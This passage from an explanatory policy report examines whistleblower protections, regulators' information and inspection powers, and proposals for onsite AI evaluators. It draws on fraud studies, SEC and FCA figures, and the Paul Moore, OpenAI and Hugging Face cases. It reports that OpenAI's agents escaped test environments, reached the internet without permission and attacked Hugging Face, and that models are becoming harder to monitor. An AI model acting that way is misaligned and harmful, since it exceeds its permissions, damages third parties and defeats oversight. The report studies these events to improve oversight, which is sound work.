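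Dana would have European protection against retaliation only if her contract came under EU law. California law might not protect her either, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those she may tell, and a court may or may not count the AI Office as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. AIWI suggests that some Americans could get protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure and legal advice. For most people outside Europe, then, the tool's safety depends on its anonymity. Dana could reduce the risk by also reporting the broken framework to California's Attorney General, though that would not make her message to Brussels protected.

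### The federal proposal

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would remove many of these distinctions. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed it in May 2025 with support from both parties. As Luskin describes it, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the industry. They could report a possible security vulnerability or violation in good faith without having to prove that anyone had broken the law or show a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The bill would also provide full remedies and void arbitration agreements.

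The bill was still a proposal in November 2025, when AIWI called it "envisioned". It would help Dana most if she were a contractor, or if the company had promised nothing about testing in its framework.

It would not by itself give her a federal official who could act on her report. SB 53 already lets covered employees report to a federal authority, but in early 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found that no such authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI.

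## How often insiders alert regulators before harm

Legal protection makes it safer for employees to warn a regulator, but it is hard to say how often they do so before harm occurs, because nobody seems to have counted the problems insiders knew about and checked which ones they reported in time. The closest evidence comes from studies of who exposes corporate fraud and from financial regulators' published figures on tips. For AI companies, there are only a few cases.

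### Who exposed large American frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004, a period that includes Enron and WorldCom. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets and dropped cases that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums. They then read the press coverage to find out who first revealed each fraud.

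This left 216 cases. The companies' own directors and managers exposed 64 of them, according to *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a summary of the study in the magazine Business Ethics. Other people exposed the remaining 152. The magazine's percentages for these people add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of the 152. The last column converts them to shares of all 216.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Approximate share of all 216 |
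|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 12% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 15% | 11% |
| Analysts | 14% | 10% |
| Media | 13% | 9% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 8% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 5% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% | 4% |
| Shareholders | 3% | 2% |
| Law firms | 3% | 2% |

Employees were the largest group by a small margin. Each of these companies had a large staff, some of whom must have seen something wrong, yet someone other than an employee exposed the fraud in about seven cases out of eight. A few of the 64 internal cases may also have started with an employee who complained to a manager.

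Employees had good reason to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their job.

Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, together exposed fewer cases than employees and the media did. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), used somewhat different figures but found that this began to change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. People with an explicit duty to detect fraud found 35% of cases before the Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

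The study measures who exposed a fraud, not who warned a regulator. An employee who called a newspaper counts the same as one who called the SEC. Investors had usually been overpaying for the shares for months or years before a fraud came out, so even a successful whistleblower in this sample mostly stopped a harm already under way.

### The frauds that stayed hidden

A sample of known frauds cannot show how many stayed secret. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the hidden share using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts came under unusually close scrutiny.

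The logic is simple if fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Call that common rate f. Let d be the normal chance that a fraud comes to light, and d* the higher chance under close scrutiny. Then:

share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of Andersen's former clients with one = (f × d) ÷ (f × d*) = d ÷ d*

The unknown rate of fraud cancels out when the rate of exposed fraud in normal conditions is divided by the rate under close scrutiny. This leaves the ratio of the normal chance of exposure to d*, the chance under close scrutiny, which the evidence suggested was about one-third. Close scrutiny will still miss some frauds, so d* is at most 1. The normal chance of exposure is then at most about one-third, which means at least about two frauds in three stay hidden.

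The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which readers may doubt because of Enron. If they were more dishonest, part of the difference would reflect extra fraud rather than extra scrutiny, and the true detection rate would be higher. The paper estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

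Together, the two studies imply that employees exposed about 4% of all frauds, if they exposed 12% of the known frauds and those are a third of the total. The studies used different samples, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The study also has a bias in the other direction, because it probably misses the warnings that worked best. If an employee warns a regulator early and the regulator quietly makes the company stop, there may be no lawsuit or headline, and the case never enters the data. The study cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing, which would be the most useful number to have.

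The 4% figure may not apply to AI. Managers who commit fraud know about it and hide it, so an employee may be the only honest source. At an AI company, the staff may not have noticed a flaw at all.

### What happens to tips

The SEC runs the best-known whistleblower programme. It pays people between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, including about 12,000 from two people.

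That leaves about 15,000 tips from everyone else. The agency granted awards in 31 cases that year, or about one for every 480 of these tips. This ratio understates how many tips were useful, because smaller cases earn no award and most awards relate to tips from earlier years. The SEC (2026) filed 235 standalone enforcement actions in the following fiscal year. Even if a separate tip had started each one, only about one tip in 64 would have led to an action.

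Many of these tips came from outsiders. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, which an outside investor can often see.

Some tips reached the SEC while harm could still be prevented. The agency paid one whistleblower about $2 million for information that led it to open an investigation and alerted staff to a possible ongoing fraud. It reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting.

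The FCA, the FSA's successor in the UK, gets far fewer reports and acts on a much larger share of them. According to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), it received 1,375 in the year to March 2026, up 22% on the year before. It closed 1,252 cases:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or a skilled person's report | 59 | 5% |
| Other action to reduce harm, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
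| Informed the FCA's wider work, with no direct action | 662 | 53% |
| Recorded for future reference | 43 | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates | 24 | 2% |

The gap between the two agencies arises partly because the FCA counts a visit or a letter as action, while the SEC figures above count only formal cases. It also arises because the FCA supervises firms, so an official who hears a vague worry about a firm's managers can question the firm the same week without having to prove anything. In one case, concerns about the competence of a firm's leaders led to a skilled person's report, which the old FSA rarely ordered.

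The split between significant and lesser action can change a lot between quarters. In the second quarter of 2026, the FCA took significant action in 56 of the cases it closed, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*. The share of cases with any direct action barely changed, from 44.3% to 43.0%.

Neither agency's report gives the number of tips that came before the harm, which is the most important figure here. The FCA's figures do suggest that an AI supervisor should expect few reports. The FCA regulates nearly 35,000 businesses and receives about four reports a year for every 100 of them. At that rate, ten frontier developers would produce one report every two and a half years. The real figure should be higher because frontier developers are larger than most FCA-regulated firms, but it would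 probably still be too low for meaningful statistics.

### Whether money brings better tips

Dyck and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by comparing healthcare with other industries. The US False Claims Act allows someone who exposes a fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government buys a great deal of healthcare, so employees in that industry have a much better chance of a reward than employees elsewhere. In the published version of the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

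Money may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. But Dyck and colleagues concluded that money helps explain why employees come forward, and their 2007 draft found no increase in frivolous suits. A 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that awards encourage whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

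British regulators took the opposite view in 2014. The FCA and the PRA studied the American programmes and advised Parliament against copying them, saying there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The healthcare results already made that position hard to defend.

Recent SEC figures are harder to interpret. The agency's whistleblower awards fell from $255 million in fiscal year 2024 to $60 million in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that they recovered to more than $158 million across 65 awards in 2026. Advocates warned that lower payments would discourage people from reporting, but tips rose in 2025, even excluding those from two people who sent thousands. The advocates could still be right, because a person deciding whether to report in 2025 may not have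 known that payments were falling, and one very large award can change a year's total.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers whistleblowers any money. Copying the SEC's formula, which pays them 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, would do little in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the award for one violation would be at most $300,000. Even that would not be paid, because the SEC requires sanctions above $1 million. A senior engineer at a frontier developer could easily have far more than $300,000 at stake in salary and shares. The same formula would create a much stronger incentive in Europe, where a company with €10 billion in turnover faces a fine of up to €300 million, and 10% of that is €30 million.

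For now, an AI company employee who wants a whistleblower reward has to rely on securities law. That law may cover a false statement to investors about safety, but it is poorly suited to a report about an AI agent that keeps getting onto the internet.

### Paul Moore's warning at HBOS

Regulators can also receive an early warning and do little with it. Paul Moore, former head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, said in evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009 that he had told the board the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture had outrun its controls.

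James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in late 2004. Moore took his concerns to the FSA that December, nearly four years before the bank failed, which makes his one of the earliest warnings in this history.

HBOS commissioned KPMG, the accountants it already paid to audit the bank, to investigate. KPMG did not support Moore's allegations, and the FSA accepted that the changes HBOS had made to its risk department were appropriate. Moore settled his legal claim against the bank and agreed to keep quiet. In the same month that he went to the FSA, the regulator removed the extra capital requirement it had imposed on HBOS.

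Moore's evidence became public only after the collapse. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned the day after the evidence came out. He denied that he had dismissed Moore for raising concerns.

Listening to Moore would not necessarily have saved HBOS. His department dealt largely with compliance, including how the retail bank sold its products, while the losses that sank HBOS came mostly from commercial lending and its dependence on wholesale funding. The FSA had also worried about the bank's growth before he came forward. Moore could have added evidence that the people responsible for controlling that growth were losing arguments inside the bank, which is hard to learn from managers in a meeting. To use that evidence, the FSA would have had to test his account itself, or at least send someone the bank had not chosen.

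### Agreements not to criticise OpenAI

The first big dispute about insiders at AI companies was over their contracts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

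In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that prevented criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

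SB 53 later turned part of this into law, though not the protection for going public.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with staff, which they said discouraged employees from contacting the authorities and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. This is probably the clearest public example of AI employees using an official channel, but the complaint was about the terms of the agreements, so making or judging it required no knowledge of a model.

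### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). In emails the Times saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

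Marcus is a longtime critic of OpenAI, and his account relies on the employees and their emails, but it fits what OpenAI later disclosed about the warning signs it missed. How much whistleblowers can add to a company's own reports depends on whether staff recognize problems before harm occurs. In this important case, some did, but their managers overruled them, and no law required the company to tell anyone outside. Of the three channels, only an employee's report could have reached a regulator in time.

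The two employees told their bosses, as insiders usually do. They may not have thought of going to the Attorney General, or they may have doubted that the law let them report poor monitoring. A report might not have prevented the breach. It would have described a specific weakness in tests that were still running, which is more than most tips contain, but an official would still have needed to understand it and press the company about it within weeks.

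Most of the other insiders who spoke up in 2026 did so after the incidents, or to the public. The employees who told Reuters about the German wiki did both.

A researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that lawmakers called for new rules after Coxon warned about AI escaping human control. Three senators from opposite ends of the debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) describes similar urgency in the House.

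This was far more effective than any hotline at getting attention. A general warning about where the technology is heading helps lawmakers, but it gives supervisors nothing to inspect. A short email about unmonitored tests would have been more useful to them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's review of it. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes for the safety team.

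The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. All three deny leaking concerns about monitoring to the press. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

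OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and dismissing someone who works on safety is not necessarily retaliation. But the three wrote in a joint letter that the company's handling of the dismissals was making current employees "afraid to speak". If that is true, regulators may receive fewer warnings, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

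METR is also not a public authority, so an employee who tells it too much may have less protection under SB 53 than one who reports directly to the state.

### Reports to the AI supervisors

None of these accounts mentions an insider's report to Cal OES, the California Attorney General or the AI Office, and no such report appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has made one, because both California and the AI Office keep such reports confidential and an employee who has made one has good reason to keep quiet.

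The first official evidence should come from the Attorney General's yearly summaries, which begin in January 2027. Because so few companies are covered, the number of reports alone won't be very informative. It would be more useful to know, for each report, when the employee first saw the problem, when the report arrived and whether any harm had happened by then.

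## Powers to demand information and inspect AI developers

An official who receives a tip from an employee needs a way to check it. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test its models and fine it. SB 53 gives California's officials no such powers, so the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has had to investigate OpenAI with powers that apply to any business. Since September 2026, officials and some AI developers have proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, which would be closer to how American examiners supervise large banks.

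### From a question to a fine

The AI Office's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents that the Act already requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Officials can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

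The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline a simple request without risking a fine, and the Commission has to issue a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act has only one kind of request, and it is binding even when titled "simple". The provider "shall supply" the information, and the Act allows fines for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

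Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write. If an official asked why OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the June alert, OpenAI would probably send a carefully drafted account. The official could question the engineers only if OpenAI agreed.

If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives that advises on the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists a second ground for an evaluation, investigating systemic risks. On that ground, officials don't have to wait for the company's answers.

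*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how much access officials can demand. They may ask for source code, the model's weights and access to the systems that host it, and they may inspect and change the model's state while they use it. They can have as much access as the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators. Otherwise the provider could see which tests they ran and train later models to pass them.

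These powers give regulators more access to the model than to the company that runs it. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviewing staff or entering offices. Evaluators with full access to OpenAI's model might have found that it tended to escape from weak test environments, but they would not necessarily have learned that warning signs seen by one team had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage.

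The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, so sending questionnaires is not enough. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs evidence of an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. But the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, so the Commission would have had to order something else, such as a halt to the tests.

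Fines are the last step. The European Commission's *Article 92* confirms that a provider can be fined for refusing access to a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A fine therefore comes long after a problem, but the prospect of one gives companies a reason to answer the earlier questions properly.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

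The AI Office's scientific panel consists of independent experts, mostly academics, who serve 24-month terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model. The alert must state the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or demand measures. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which subjects the provider to the duties in Article 55. A third of the members can authorise a request for information the panel needs for its work, but the Commission decides whether to send it to the company.

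The panel can raise a concern without waiting for a company or an employee to report one. Its members may also notice a pattern across several developers. But they work outside the companies, so they are more likely to spot a danger in a released model than in one that only a developer's staff can use. The rules on EUR-Lex call for members to publish declarations of interest.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission. Members discussed models escaping control, whether humans can still monitor them, and AI systems that help build their own successors.

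### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August, 22 days after OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face, so it could not have compelled anyone to answer questions before the breach. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thought the requests were not as simple as their title suggested.

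Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later described three topics: security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office was therefore asking every leading provider about weaknesses that had contributed to the breach at one of them. This has an advantage over waiting for incident reports, because a company with the same weakness might not have had an incident yet.

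OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, and by 12 October the Commission was publicly demanding answers from both companies about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission has apparently not published its reasons, but its later questions suggest what the documents lacked.

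In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from the news site Rapporteur. Some were very basic. Four months after the breach at Hugging Face, the Commission was still trying to find out how many similar incidents there had been. A formal request lets officials choose the questions instead of relying on what a company decides to cover in the documents it volunteers.

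*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Almost 15 weeks after the first requests, the Commission had therefore not yet used its power to evaluate a model in these cases.

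The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing may explain some of the caution. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

Staffing is another limit. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. That would be four people for each of ten frontier developers, slightly fewer than the FSA had for RBS. In an open letter in November, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

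### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a developer's records, question its staff or test its models, so under the Act the agency can only review the information it receives. The Attorney General can sue over a breach of the Act, but only after learning of it.

An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of large developers, starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added this requirement in July 2025. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

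The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, not whether the protocol was good. They would still have had a reason to look at internal records every year, which nobody outside the companies has under the final Act. Even if the final Act had kept the audits, they would have started about three and a half years after the incidents of 2026.

The draft also banned contracts that would stop outside safety assessors from disclosing certain concerns to the Attorney General. This ban might have been more useful in 2026 than the audits, because organisations such as METR were already examining developers' work. The final Act's ban on such contracts covers only employees.

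The audits in the vetoed SB 1047 would have started much sooner, on 1 January 2026. According to the LegiPlex summary, the Attorney General could have obtained an auditor's unredacted report on request. An official could then have compared the auditor's findings with what the company published.

### A subpoena and a lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General can investigate an AI company without relying on SB 53. State consumer protection law covers unlawful and unfair practices by any business, and the Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony when investigating a possible violation. These powers apply whether or not an event was a critical safety incident, so Bonta could ask about the Hugging Face breach even though Cal OES had decided that it did not have to be reported.

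Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026. Around 1 October he announced an investigative subpoena demanding more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He said developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks both during testing and after release. On that view, OpenAI could not avoid questions by arguing that its agents had escaped from a test, an argument that has complicated enforcement in Europe.

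Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI through his oversight of charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it restructured its business in October 2025, it made commitments to his office, including some on safety. Those commitments give him a reason to keep asking how the company manages safety even when no incident has occurred. Most other developers have no charity behind them, so he would have little such leverage over the rest of the industry.

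In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a questionnaire, because each side can obtain internal documents and question witnesses under oath. But a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as it can, and the case can last for years.

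These tools came late. Bonta announced the subpoena about 82 days after the intrusion began, and LAist reported the lawsuit 46 days after that. The subpoena may still help prevent the next incident, especially if it reveals weaknesses that OpenAI has not fixed. On 30 September OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misaligned activity, so there was still much to investigate.

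### Plans for evaluators inside the companies

In September Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. A developer that chooses an audit under SB 813 can cite it in court if someone later sues over harm, but the audit does not settle the case. AB 1405, which starts in 2029, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

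The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, directed officials to advise on a stronger measure, requiring every large frontier developer to host verification organisations onsite for "periodic audits and evaluations". They also had to consider independent checks of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover more losses of control.

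The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. State standards would fix a weakness of SB 53, under which an auditor could only check whether a company had kept its own promises.

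A new bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so this one would take effect in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agree to speed it up. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign it. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, so even if the law took effect sooner, there might be few approved auditors.

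Federal opposition is another obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration focused on removing regulation it considers burdensome, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

New York has put its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. It is not yet clear whether the department could use its rule-making authority to inspect AI developers regularly. If it could, the AI office would have colleagues who know how to run examinations. Illinois already requires independent audits.

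The federal government has relied on promises from developers. In September 2026, OpenAI and other developers committed to more internal oversight and independent auditing under a White House accord that Duball describes as nonbinding. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make their commitments more specific.

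Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would give evaluators time to find problems first. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act guarantees them that time.

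### How the plans compare with a bank examiner

| Arrangement | How often | Access to staff and systems | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners at the largest US banks | All year | Managers, files and controls, often from an office in the bank | Public employees | Ratings, formal findings and enforcement |
| EU AI Office | When it sends a request or opens an evaluation | Written answers; up to employee-level access to a model | Public employees, or experts the Commission vets | Mitigation measures, withdrawal of a model and fines |
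| California Attorney General | After a suspected violation | Documents and testimony under subpoena | Elected official | Lawsuits |
| Onsite verifiers in California's order | Periodically | Not settled | State-designated organisations; funding not settled | The recommendations give the state an emergency shutdown power |
| New York's office | As incident reports arrive | Not settled | Public employees | Rules, with penalties under the state's law |
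| Auditors under the White House accord | Not settled | Whatever the company agrees to | The company hires them | None |
| Evaluators in Amodei's proposal | Working inside the laboratory | Not settled | Depends on who appoints and pays them | The government could block risky training |

Inspection frequency may matter more than the other columns for catching fast-moving problems. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission 46 days before they attacked Hugging Face. An inspector who visited once a year, on a date unrelated to the problem, would have about a 13% chance of visiting during those 46 days. Quarterly visits would raise the chance to about 50%, and monthly visits would guarantee at least one visit in that period.

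A visit on the last day would leave no time to act. If the company needed two weeks to fix its controls, the chances of a visit in time would fall to about 9% for annual visits and 35% for quarterly ones, while monthly visits would still be frequent enough. An inspector would also have to find the right logs and recognise what they meant, which OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do. These figures are therefore upper limits, but they suggest that the annual audits in SB 53's draft would have been a poor way to catch a problem like this.

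The AI Office comes closest to a bank examiner in its power to act, and it could have deeper access to a model than an examiner needs at a bank. But it has no routine reason to be inside a company. Evaluators working inside the company would have one, but without a public authority behind them they could only advise managers, and managers at OpenAI had reportedly already overruled their own staff.

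### Cost, security, secrecy and capture

The cost of onsite evaluators depends on how closely lawmakers copy bank supervision. One American agency kept about 30 people at Citibank. Placing 30 at each of ten frontier developers would take 300 people, more than twice the AI Office's staff. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the annual bill would be $15 million per developer. That is 3% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.03% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

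Cost is therefore a good reason to start with smaller teams and concentrate them at the largest developers, but not a strong argument against having teams at all. Finding qualified people will probably be harder than finding the money. Anyone who can judge whether a frontier model is hiding something could earn a great deal by working for its developer, and the California committee was already worried in 2025 that there were too few auditors.

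Security is a harder problem. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a spy could bribe or hack. The Commission can switch off logging to keep a developer from watching its evaluators, but this could also make it harder for the developer to catch a thief. Most evaluations, however, do not require anyone to take away a copy of the weights, and evaluators can work on the company's own machines. The European rules require access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and they require the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

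Companies also worry that evaluators will reveal secrets to competitors. Regulators can address much of this concern with confidentiality rules, as bank supervisors do, and experts who work for the AI Office must keep what they learn confidential. A legal right of access could also make it clearer to employees what they can share. One of the safety staff whom OpenAI fired says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. If the law specified what staff must show an official evaluator, a company could less easily decide afterwards that they had shown too much.

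However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a confidential examination was thorough, whereas they can criticise a published report. An AI supervisor could reduce this problem by publishing how many examinations it had carried out, how long they took and how many serious findings remained open, without naming the models.

One danger people call "regulatory capture" is that large companies will shape the rules to burden their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's plan, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could benefit if expensive rules kept smaller competitors out, so lawmakers have reason to examine its proposals sceptically. Exempting smaller developers would reduce that danger, though some of their models may also be dangerous. Voluntary rules do not avoid the problem. Semafor's sources said that Meta's chief executive,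 Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated a draft of the White House commitments before the companies met the president.

The other danger is that evaluators will become too close to the companies they examine. The European rules require the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or funding. If the Commission applied this strictly, it could exclude many of the people with the most experience of frontier models, because they often gained that experience through agreements with developers. A supervisor could still use them alongside its own staff and rotate them between companies.

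Letting the developer choose and pay its own examiner is harder to defend. The FSA relied on that arrangement when HBOS's own auditor reviewed Paul Moore's warning. The White House accord leaves developers to hire their own auditors.
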